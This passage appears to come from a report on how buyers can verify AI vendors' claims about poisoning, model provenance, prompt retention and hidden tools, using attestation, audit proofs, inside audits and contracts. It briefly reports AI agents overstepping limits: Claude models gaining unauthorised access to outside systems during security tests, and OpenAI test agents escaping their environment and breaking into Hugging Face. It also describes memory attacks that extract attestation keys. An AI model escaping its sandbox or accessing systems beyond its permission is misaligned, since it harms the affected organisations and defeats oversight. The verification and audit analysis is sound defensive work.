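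Somebody has to read the source code to find that line. They also have to build the program from the source and confirm that they get 7f3a, because otherwise the vendor could publish one program and run another. Even then, if the program loads its settings after the measurement, the vendor could switch logging on later without changing the measurement.

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that attestation doesn't rule out weaknesses or backdoors in the attested software, and argues for opening that software to review. Such a review takes a lot of work, and each new release can make part of it outdated. The security firm NCC Group (2025), for example, lists 85 person-days for its review of Google's Private AI Compute, including 21 on the architecture and 20 on the cryptography and attestation.

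However, not every buyer has to read the code. If all users' devices accept only the same logged releases, one competent researcher who finds code that records user data can warn everyone. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, says the service never stores data. Researchers can look for a counterexample in the specific software that the log identifies, whereas an ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) promise gives them nothing to inspect. Similar evidence could help customers of OpenAI's Private Safety Processing.

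### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that require physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both use a small device fitted between the memory modules and their slots. Both exploit the fact that the affected processors always encrypt identical data at the same memory address the same way. An attacker who watches or manipulates the encrypted memory can therefore work out secrets without breaking the encryption.

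The worst secret to lose is an attestation key, because anyone who holds it could produce a valid-looking report for a machine that protects nothing. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that TEE.fail can extract such a key from machines with Intel's TDX. The paper also describes a new attack on an older generation of AMD server chips that extracts a root secret using software alone.

Intel and AMD don't intend these features to stop attacks that need physical access to the memory. However, AMD's current firmware addresses part of the problem by checking for one kind of memory manipulation when the machine starts and including the result in the attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* points out that a cheap device for an older type of memory evaded a similar check. According to *TEE Anchor*, removing the shared weakness requires changing the encryption engine inside the processor,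 so a buyer can't expect a software update to remove it from existing machines.

*TEE Anchor* also notes that a guarded data centre makes these attacks harder. This protects well against outsiders, but not against the company that runs the building. A vendor that rents machines from a large cloud company would need that company's help to attack them. If the vendor owns the machines, their attestations give much weaker assurance against tampering by the vendor itself. Some of the marketplace sellers in the Dragos study seemed to be individuals working from home, where they could fit such a device undisturbed. A buyer should therefore ask who has physical access to the machines as well as which chips they use.

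### Proving which model answered

Tests that compare only text often miss lower-precision copies of a model. A cooperative vendor can make these copies easier to catch by first publishing a hash of the model's weights combined with a secret random number. The hash reveals nothing about the weights, but the vendor can't later claim that the hash belongs to a different model.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, build an audit on such a commitment. They cite a cost of about 20% for running a model inside confidential Nvidia hardware, and they want something cheaper that works on ordinary AI chips. Their method requires proof for only a few randomly chosen answers:

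1. The vendor commits to the full-precision version of its model.
2. For every request, it records some of the model's internal figures at each choice of token and sends the user a commitment to them with the answer. This takes about 1 KB of storage per token, and the vendor can delete the record after a set time if nobody asks for an audit.
3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals who they are and demands a proof.
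4. The vendor runs the committed model on the same request, forces it to make the same choices as in the original answer, and proves how far the two sets of figures differ.

Forcing the choices matters because a tiny rounding difference can change one word, after which two honest runs may write completely different text. With the choices fixed, the auditor can compare the runs token by token. One measure is the total variation distance between the probabilities *p* and *q* that the two runs give to each possible token:

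> distance = ½ Σ |p − q|

A request fails if too many of its tokens have a large distance. The table shows the results for a vendor that claims to serve Llama 3 70B at 16-bit precision.

| What the vendor really runs | Tokens with a distance above 0.1 | Requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The claimed model | 0.017% | Under 0.001% |
| An 8-bit copy | 1.7% | 5% to 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 42% to 99% |

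Across the four models tested, the method flagged 1.3% to 10.3% of the requests that 8-bit copies answered. The false alarm rate is an estimate from a statistical model, because none of the few thousand honest requests failed.

Even a low detection rate is useful if the auditor sends enough requests. Suppose the vendor cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of those. Each audited request then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the vendor, and about 3,000 requests give a 95% chance of at least one flag. Guo and colleagues suggest checking 3,000 requests a day and tolerating up to three flags, so that an honest vendor would almost never fail. The cheating vendor would then fail on about 35% of days and have a 99% chance of failing at least once in ten days.

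Keeping the records reduced the vendor's capacity by 0.3% to 1.0%. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the original answer, but a busy service would have to prove only a tiny share of its answers.

The method is much weaker against rare cheating. If the vendor in the example cheats on 1% of requests instead of 10%, the same daily rule would catch it on about 0.03% of days, which gives about a 9% chance of catching it over a year. Guo and colleagues assume that a vendor cheats to save money and so has little reason to cheat rarely. That is reasonable for a vendor that substitutes a cheaper model, but not for one that targets a single customer. Their prototype also produces its proofs inside an Intel TDX enclave, so the proofs depend on the kind of hardware that TEE.fail broke, although the chips that answer customers need no special protection.

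A purely mathematical proof avoids that dependence but takes much more computing time and memory. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divided one run of Llama-2-70B into 163 pieces, committed to the values that pass between them, and proved five of the pieces. This took 21 minutes on a machine with 2 TB of memory, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. Two of the five were always the pieces that handle the prompt and the answer. The other three were drawn at random from the remaining 161, so the chance of catching a single false piece among those 161 was 3/161, or about 1.9%. An auditor would need 160 such audits of the same fault for a 95% chance of catching it.

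The vendor must not control how the sample is drawn. Otherwise it could keep altering its false values until the sample missed them. In a test on the much smaller GPT-2, each attempt took only 12.5 milliseconds. An auditor can prevent such retries by supplying the random number after the vendor has committed to its values.

Lim and Yong also warn that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". If a vendor commits to a weak model and calls it the flagship, every proof will pass. For an open-weight model, anyone can check the commitment by computing the hash from the published file. For a closed model, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, offer a partial answer. The vendor proves the score that the committed model achieves on chosen text, without revealing its weights. A buyer could then at least know that the committed model performs as well as the advertised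 one on that text. Proving the operations the paper covered took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

### Proving how the vendor trained it

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defined the problem that later work on training proofs addresses. It calls a solution a Proof-of-Training-Data, which is any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier of which data produced a model. The paper builds on proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme for showing that someone had done the training.

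The developer gives the verifier a transcript that contains the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A dishonest developer could invent a transcript that ends in the right weights, so the verifier makes three checks.

First, the developer has to compute the random seed for training from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing one character of one document would scramble the order. This makes it very hard to find a second, innocent-looking dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

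Next, the verifier tests whether each checkpoint remembers the data that the developer says came just before it:

> memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the training example

In experiments on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, memorisation peaked just after the model had trained on an example and then faded. A fake checkpoint made by blending two real ones didn't show this peak. Checking 1% of the data for this peak would require about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

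Finally, the verifier reruns a few suspicious stretches of training and compares the results with the saved checkpoints. This can expose undisclosed data, which the memorisation test can't detect because the verifier doesn't have that data to test.

Choi and colleagues say the procedure can miss a modest amount of extra data added in a few places, so it can't reliably detect planted backdoors. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used would be far too few to stand out in a transcript of billions of tokens. Choi and colleagues also say that the procedure doesn't fit reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist in advance, and that the verifier has to see the developer's data and weights.

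Retraining is also hard to check because different chips round numbers slightly differently. The verifier has to accept small mismatches, and a dishonest vendor could hide changes within that tolerance. Newer systems make training exactly repeatable. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a model for which anyone can rerun any step of pretraining, even on a laptop, and get the same result to the last bit. However, the core calculations ran several times slower than usual. Partly for that reason, its developers trained it on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, which scores better on benchmarks.

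Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, apply exact repetition to fine-tuning, where it is cheaper. The vendor seals a record of every training step, and only then does the auditor choose which steps to rerun. If *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor picks *s* at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

> 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 10 picks from 200 steps, this is 5% for one false step and 41% for ten.

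In a trial on a model with 7 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues planted two false reports and one skipped update among 100 training steps. The auditor's program sampled ten steps, passed the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the vendor's record gave the size of an update as zero but the rerun gave 0.085. The check took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Recording the process and making it exactly repeatable slowed training by 13% to 50% at this model size, depending on the length of the texts. The auditor still has to see the data and the model's internal states.

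### Proving fine-tuning without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that disclosure. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the vendor commits to its dataset, starting model and training settings before training begins. For each training step, the vendor then proves that the examples came from the committed dataset and that the weights were updated according to the settings. The system combines these proofs into one, which shows that the finished model came from the stated base by the stated method. The vendor can also prove that it met a quota, such as a limit on medical examples, without revealing any of the examples.

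Each step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove. The final proof was about 4 MB and took less than 0.2 seconds to check. These figures are hard to apply because the set-up and results don't give the size of the base model. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does give sizes for six models, which range from 3 to 13 billion parameters. A step on a single training example took 122 to 249 seconds to prove on one Nvidia A100 chip, plus 156 to 554 seconds to prepare the commitments.

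At those speeds, proving one pass through 10,000 examples would take about 32 days for the smallest model and 93 days for the slowest 13-billion-parameter model. A vendor could split the work among many chips, so this is expensive but possible for a small, high-stakes job. Both systems cover only LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the base model unchanged. Akgül and colleagues say that proving the training of all the weights remains expensive, and Liang and colleagues call it "prohibitively expensive" for models of this type.

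A training proof ends with a hash of the finished model, and an attestation or answer audit has to start from the same hash. Otherwise the vendor could prove one model's history and serve another. The hashes don't match automatically, because the mathematical proofs use simplified arithmetic that ordinary services don't. Lim and Yong's simplified version of a small Llama-style model chose the same next token as the normal version only about 85% of the time.

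### Which proof covers which claim

The table assumes that each proof works as designed and that the vendor has linked it to the model on sale.

| Claim | Attestation | Audited answers | Replayed training | Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists poisoned data | Not covered: a poisoned model can run in genuine hardware | Not covered: the committed model may be the poisoned one | Partly covered: it can expose large undisclosed additions but not poison in the declared data | Partly covered: it rules out undeclared fine-tuning data but not poison in the declared data or the base |
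| Origin and fine-tuning are as stated | Partly covered: it can identify the weights but not how the vendor made them | Partly covered: it ties answers to the committed weights but not to their history | Partly covered: the auditor checks only a sample of the steps | Covered for LoRA steps from a named base, but not for the base's own history |
| Prompts are not kept | Partly covered: it identifies the code, which somebody must read | Not covered: storing a prompt doesn't change the answer | Not covered: it concerns training, not storage | Not covered: it concerns training, not storage |
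| No hidden tools or extra parties | Partly covered: readers can find calls in the code but can't see beyond the protected machine | Partly covered: it can expose text the model didn't write but not a copy sent elsewhere | Not covered: it concerns training, not live requests | Not covered: it concerns training, not live requests |

Only one of the 16 cells is marked "covered", and it is for a kind of proof that few buyers could get today. Attestation is the most useful of the four kinds of proof for retention and hidden tools, which concern what happens to live requests.

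### What lies outside every proof

A proof about training data starts from the dataset the vendor committed to. If that dataset was already poisoned, every training step will still replay exactly and the zero-knowledge proof will pass. Xia and colleagues explicitly say their audit doesn't cover harmful data in the committed dataset. Source and licence labels have the same weakness. Akgül and colleagues' system can store them with each example, but the vendor supplies them, so the proof can't show whether a court record labelled "licensed" was stolen.

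A proof about live requests doesn't cover anything that happens before a request reaches the protected machine. In many services, the buyer's encryption ends earlier, at a router or at the load balancer in front of the model. A company that reads the text there can keep a copy and pass the request on, and the protected machine will still handle it as promised. One of the thieves in the Dragos study may have copied requests at about this point.

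Apple's design closes this gap by having the user's device encrypt the request for the protected machine, so anything in between carries only encrypted text. A buyer can check whether another service does the same by finding out whose key its software uses to encrypt requests. If that key isn't in the attestation report, or tied to it by a signature, somebody outside the protected machine may be able to read the prompt.

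## What an auditor with inside access can check

Most of the evidence missing from a vendor's proofs is in its files and logs or known to its staff, so an auditor needs inside access to examine it.

An auditor who can only send requests to a hosted model sees no more than a customer does. The vendor limits the number of requests, may recognise the auditor's account, and can change the model during the audit.

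### The records that bear on each claim

| Claim | Records that would settle most of it | Who holds them | What an auditor limited to requests has to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists poisoned data | Training-data lineage (where each part of the data came from and what happened to it), filter logs, drill results, weights to scan | The vendor, and the base model's developer for pretraining | Whether a backdoor exists, from the inputs somebody thought to try |
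| Origin and fine-tuning are as stated | Weights of the model and its alleged base, training settings, saved checkpoints, data licences, computing bills | The vendor and the cloud company that sold it computing time | Descent, from shared mistakes, and training data, from marks planted beforehand |
| Prompts are not kept | Storage inventory, logging settings, records of deletion jobs, backups | The vendor, its cloud company and every other company on the route | Storage, from whether anybody uses a canary |
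| No hidden tools or extra parties | Tool-call logs, records of outgoing connections, suppliers' invoices | The vendor and its suppliers | Tools, from surprising knowledge, token counts and response times |

Access to the weights helps an auditor check claims about data poisoning and fine-tuning provenance, but it hardly helps with data retention or hidden tool use, which require outside-the-box access. To check provenance, an auditor with the weights of both the vendor's model and its suspected base can compare them number by number instead of looking for shared mistakes in their answers. The vendor's computing records can settle questions that no test on the model could, such as how much of Composer 2's training came from Kimi.

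Inside access helps least with poisoning. Data lineage can show that the vendor skipped a source, and an auditor with the weights can run scanners on them, but neither method can rule out a backdoor.

The vendor writes most of these records, so a careful auditor looks for matching records written by someone else. For example, if a vendor's tool logs list 25,000 web searches in a month but the search company billed it for 40,000, the vendor has to explain the other 15,000.

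An honest vendor can also miss incidents in its own logs. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude might have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

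Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four is encouraging but compatible with a detection rate as low as about 47%.

### A retention audit from the inside

An inside audit of a zero data retention (ZDR) promise might go like this:

1. **List the storage.** The auditor starts with the cloud company's bills rather than the vendor's diagram, because a forgotten database still costs money.
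2. **Send marked requests.** From an ordinary customer account, the auditor sends a few hundred requests through every feature the claim covers, each with its own random string.
3. **Plant some strings on purpose.** The auditor places other strings directly in a few of the listed stores. If the search in the next step misses them, the search doesn't work.
4. **Search everything.** The auditor looks for the strings once the responses are complete, after any permitted cache should have expired, and again a month later. The search has to cover compressed copies, and it needs the keys to encrypted ones.
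5. **Read the settings.** The auditor checks which code decides whether to log a request and who can change it, then asks the engineers what they do when they are chasing a bug.

The search should cover every store. If one store out of 400 holds the prompts, an auditor who examines 40 at random has only a 10% chance of finding it.

A clean result here is much stronger evidence than a canary that hasn't been triggered, because it doesn't depend on a thief or scraper using what they find. But it covers only the storage locations on the list. Together AI's leaked prompts were in an online repository of test samples, and MiniMax's stored addresses were in security logs. An auditor who searched only the main request database would have missed both. The auditor also can't search suppliers' copies unless the suppliers agree.

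### Why requests alone are not enough

Casper and colleagues gave the best-known argument for deeper access in 2024. Part of their argument is that testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and the answers alone give them little basis for predicting how the model will respond to the rest. A commercial service also combines a model with hidden instructions and filters. If an auditor can't test the model separately, a filter may hide a fault that reappears when somebody gets past the filter. The answers also do little to help a developer find the cause of a failure.

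An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a bad answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also look for warning signs in the model's internal activity, or train the model a little further to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Outside-the-box access adds the developer's code and documents, which can reveal the source of a problem and any tests the developer skipped.

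There is a good case that black-box access is not enough for an audit, but white-box access can also fall short. It did when Hughes and colleagues used the weights to search for planted triggers.

### How much access, data and computing

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treat access as one of three resources that an auditor might trade against each other. The others are the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own model, called a probe, which learns to spot the fault. For each combination of resources, they trained probes of several designs and kept the best result:

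> P(access, data, compute) = best score that any tested probe reached with those resources

If two combinations give the same score, an auditor who is short of one resource can make up for it with another. P is a lower bound, since a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

They tried this on three tasks. In the first, the auditor estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. In the second, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to spot the false answers. In the third, the auditor had to tell when a language model was lying. Errors in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

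| Task | More access | More data | More computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring unequal treatment | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts it by 0.04 to 0.10 with a large enough probe | Cuts it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Spotting false answers | Raises the average AUC from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps beyond the smallest probes |
| Spotting lies | The first internal layer adds 0.13, and each later one 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds 0.17 without internal access and 0.06 with it | A probe 25 times as large adds at most 0.035 |

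The second task is the most relevant to a vendor that might deceive its auditor. When the auditor saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the AUC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries the auditor made and however large the probe was, because a bare "yes" carries no information about which input produced it. It is also harder for a vendor to fake several layers of internal activity than to swap one answer.

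If a vendor refuses internal access, an auditor could ask for 30 times as many transcripts and detect lies almost as well. The AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer. But the probes did much worse on new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the AUC averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on others. For one new kind, it fell to about chance on two of the language models, and more training data often made the results on new kinds worse. An audit report that relies on such a probe should list the kinds of lie it was trained on.

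Goyal and colleagues used small classifiers with five input features for the first two tasks and open-weight language models for the third, so the exchange rates won't carry over exactly to commercial systems. They also left out logs and documents, which matter most for checking data retention, although they say their method could include them.

### Vendors' objections and some ways round them

Vendors have real reasons to refuse auditors inside access. Model weights are valuable to thieves, training methods are trade secrets, and logs contain other customers' private text. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary API access lets people copy a model's abilities, extract some of its training data and look for ways around its safety training.

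Auditors can inspect a vendor's records without the vendor handing over copies. In an on-site review, they read the records at the vendor's offices and leave with only their notes. A secure room is stricter, because auditors must use the vendor's machines with no outside connection, and whatever leaves the room is checked. With supervised queries, the auditor writes a search or test, the vendor runs it on the real data, and the auditor sees only the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise what the auditors may not read. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and people hired to attack their systems.

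An auditor can search for their own marked strings without reading anyone else's prompts, so other customers' privacy is a weak objection to a retention audit. A dishonest vendor could run the supervised queries on a cleaned copy of the data. The strings planted in the third step above help guard against this, provided that the vendor doesn't know where they are.

Working on site doesn't guarantee a thorough review either. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation, which three researchers carried out in six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

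### What a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Most vendors can give a buyer a certificate, such as a SOC 2 report, much sooner than an audit of this kind. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, such as access rules and deletion jobs. The AICPA, the American accountants' body, publishes the criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to include the others. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a certain date, and for a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often several months to a year.

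A Type 2 report can be useful evidence about data retention if it includes confidentiality or privacy, because those categories cover the disposal of information. The accountant usually tests a sample, which can miss failures. Suppose a deletion job should run daily but failed on five days of the year. An accountant who checks 25 days at random has only about a 30% chance of picking at least one of those five. A report can also leave out a supplier's controls if it discloses the omission, which matters when a supplier runs the model.

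A SOC 2 report provides little evidence about the other claims. The criteria don't require the accountant to scan a model for backdoors or establish which base model it came from, and a list of suppliers in the report doesn't show where each request went.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. To be certified, a company has to assess risks, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The standard also lists controls that seem relevant to the four claims, such as recording where data came from, keeping event logs and managing suppliers, but a company can exclude a control if it justifies doing so. The certificate covers the company's management process, so a company could keep careful records of its data sources, earn the certificate and still have trained on data from a poisoned source.

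The buyer needs the full SOC 2 report, including its categories, dates, exceptions and excluded suppliers, or the ISO certificate's scope and the list of controls the company applied, because a badge on a website doesn't include these details.

A newer product combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certification that includes technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it promising. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so this is a supplier's view of its own market. The tests would at least examine a system's behaviour, but they wouldn't by themselves show where prompts go or what the model was trained on.

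### Four levels of assurance

Two reports can both be labeled "independently audited" even if the auditors did very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four audit levels, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would let readers see how much confidence each report justifies.

| Level | How far the auditor relies on the company | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavily, with findings mainly about particular systems | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
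| AAL-2 | Less, with more non-public information and a wider view of the company | The proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Little enough to rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

These levels were designed for the safety and security of leading AI developers, but they suit the four claims too. At the lowest level, an auditor might check a vendor's own list of databases for stored prompts. One level up, the auditor might draw up the list from cloud bills and interviews. At the top, the auditor would have the hard task of ruling out a secret copy that appears on no bill the vendor has shown. A vendor that advertises an audit should state its level, because a buyer who worries about deception gets little from an audit that relies on the vendor's list.

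Some of the proposal's many authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI companies. Those organisations would benefit from a bigger audit market.

### What METR saw and the public didn't

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the danger from its own models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared an unredacted version of the report and other materials. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot that METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). These reviews concern misbehaving models rather than stored prompts or training records, but an auditor of the four claims would face the same problems of access and secrecy.

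In August 2026 Anthropic issued a new risk report, with some passages removed from the public version. METR reviewed two sections of it on different terms, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026).

| | October review | November review |
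|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The private version and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| What METR disclosed | Anthropic redacted nothing | Every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
| Finding | The risk was probably low | The risk was low, but the models may have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

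In the October review, examples withheld from the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Someone who read only the public report could have reached the same verdict while overestimating the safeguards, and would then have been wrong about what happens when the models improve.

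Anthropic let this criticism appear in full, which counts in its favour. But readers never see the reviews that companies veto, so they can't tell from the published ones how often companies block unfavourable findings. The November terms are better in this respect because METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

### The White House accord, laws and bills

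On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

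*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026. Their minimum internal standards for safety controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor may start work before there is a standard to audit against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai adds that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that sells accredited assurance has an interest in such rules, but the accord does lack them.

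The accord would also do little to help most buyers check the four claims. Its controls cover models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and whether models break into systems. An auditor could check all of this without looking at retention logs. The operators of the hosts and routers where Dragos found stolen prompts have also made no such promise.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for national security risks before release, sometimes with their safeguards reduced (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026). In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish a framework it had reviewed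 with several AI companies. A buyer can't learn much from a model passing a test if the criteria aren't public.

State and local laws cover narrow parts of the problem. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to hire any. Goyal and colleagues note that it requires reports only of a narrow class of "critical safety incidents", which didn't include the break-in at Hugging Face. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes it as apparently too narrow to change much of what employers do. A law requiring audits of AI vendors could fail the same way if it let them choose a small enough system to audit.

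The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft from June with a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) collects other state, federal and industry plans. Some of these plans would license private verifiers to certify models, while others would create a single testing body or place outside evaluators inside the companies.

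Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims about it that an auditor could prove wrong. The objection is strong for that risk and fairly strong for data poisoning. It is much weaker for data retention, because auditors already know how to search a database for a string and mainly need the vendor's permission.

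### Who picks the auditor and who pays

The vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor, and it can deliberately choose a bad one. Suppose each auditor has a 30% chance of passing a system that should fail. If their errors are independent, a vendor that quietly approaches five auditors and publishes only a favourable report has about an 83% chance of getting one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop vendors from shopping around like this. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

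Auditors can be tied to a vendor by access and social connections as well as money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give embedded outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

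METR's October review shows that it will publish findings Anthropic can't have enjoyed, so the charge that it is no check at all seems too strong. The point about withdrawal is harder to answer. An evaluator that would lose its access by being too critical has a reason to be careful, even if nobody ever threatens it. Goyal and colleagues describe the choice as one between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence and less to look at. A buyer might reasonably want both, and should ask any auditor who paid, who set the scope and who could stop the report. (A buyer's own right to send in an auditor has to come from the contract.)

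### How soon a report goes stale

METR's review, published on 5 November, concerned the models Anthropic had in mid-July, so its findings were already 16 weeks old. A SOC 2 Type 2 report also covers a period that has ended by the time the buyer reads it. This delay matters less for claims about past events, such as how a model was trained. If an auditor has established which base model and data went into a set of weights, the finding remains true of those weights, and the buyer only needs to know whether the vendor still serves them. A finding about data retention, however, can become false as soon as an engineer switches on a log.

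Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. They suggest automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest, new reviews after major releases or incidents, and occasional deep audits of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions. A report on the four claims would need to identify the exact weights, software version, storage systems and suppliers that the auditor examined. Buyers can detect some model changes with cheap repeated tests like Chauvin's. But a new log or supplier can leave the model's answers unchanged, so the buyer will usually learn of it only if the vendor discloses it or an auditor checks again.

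## Contract terms and the decision to buy

A vendor may promise on its website that it never stores prompts but use a standard contract under which only the written agreement counts. A buyer who relied on the website could have trouble enforcing that promise. The buyer can avoid this by having the claim written into the contract as a warranty, in terms specific enough to be proved false. A warranty is a statement of fact for which the vendor is liable if it is false, even if the vendor believed it was true.

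Vendors often qualify warranties with "to the best of our knowledge". A company that fine-tuned someone else's model and never saw its training data can truthfully give such a warranty even if the model is poisoned. The company may reasonably refuse to guarantee what it can't check, but the contract should then state that the buyer carries the risk.

Penningtons' *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* recommends warranties of data integrity, rights to audit or request documents, deadlines for reporting incidents, and explicit terms on who is liable. The law firm advises settling these before signing because a poisoned model often needs retraining rather than a patch. Usable clauses for the four claims might read as follows.

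| Claim | Substance of the clause | Loophole it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Resists poisoned data | The vendor lists the data it screened and the data it didn't, supplies planted-poison drill results for each kind of poison, and reports any poisoning it discovers within 72 hours | The vendor screens only its own fine-tuning data and calls the whole model vetted |
| Origin and fine-tuning are as stated | The vendor names the base model, its version and developer, and the sources of the fine-tuning data, and updates the list before each new version goes live | "Trained in-house" is true of the last stage only, or the base changes while the product keeps its name |
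| Prompts are not kept | Neither the vendor nor any listed supplier stores text from a request in any log, backup, test collection or security record, apart from listed exceptions with time limits | The main database is clean, but an engineer has saved samples elsewhere |
| No hidden tools or extra parties | Only listed companies may receive any part of a request, only listed tools may run, and the vendor gives 30 days' notice before adding either | The contract permits sharing with "service providers", which could be anybody |

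The buyer also needs terms that give it evidence if the vendor breaks them. The contract can require the vendor to log, for each request, a random identifier chosen by the buyer, the exact model version, the host, the tools that ran and every company that received part of the text. This log contains no patient or client data, so the vendor can safely keep it for a year. A hash of the prompt would be a worse identifier, because someone who stole the log could guess a short prompt, such as a name and date of birth, and check whether the hash matched.

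### Why a large penalty may not deter

Suppose a vendor could save $200,000 a year by secretly sending some of a customer's requests to a cheaper model, and the contract sets damages of $1 million. If the customer has a 10% chance of noticing the switch and proving it, the vendor's expected cost is $100,000, or half of what it saves. To remove the incentive, the contract would need

> damages = gain from the breach / chance that the buyer catches it

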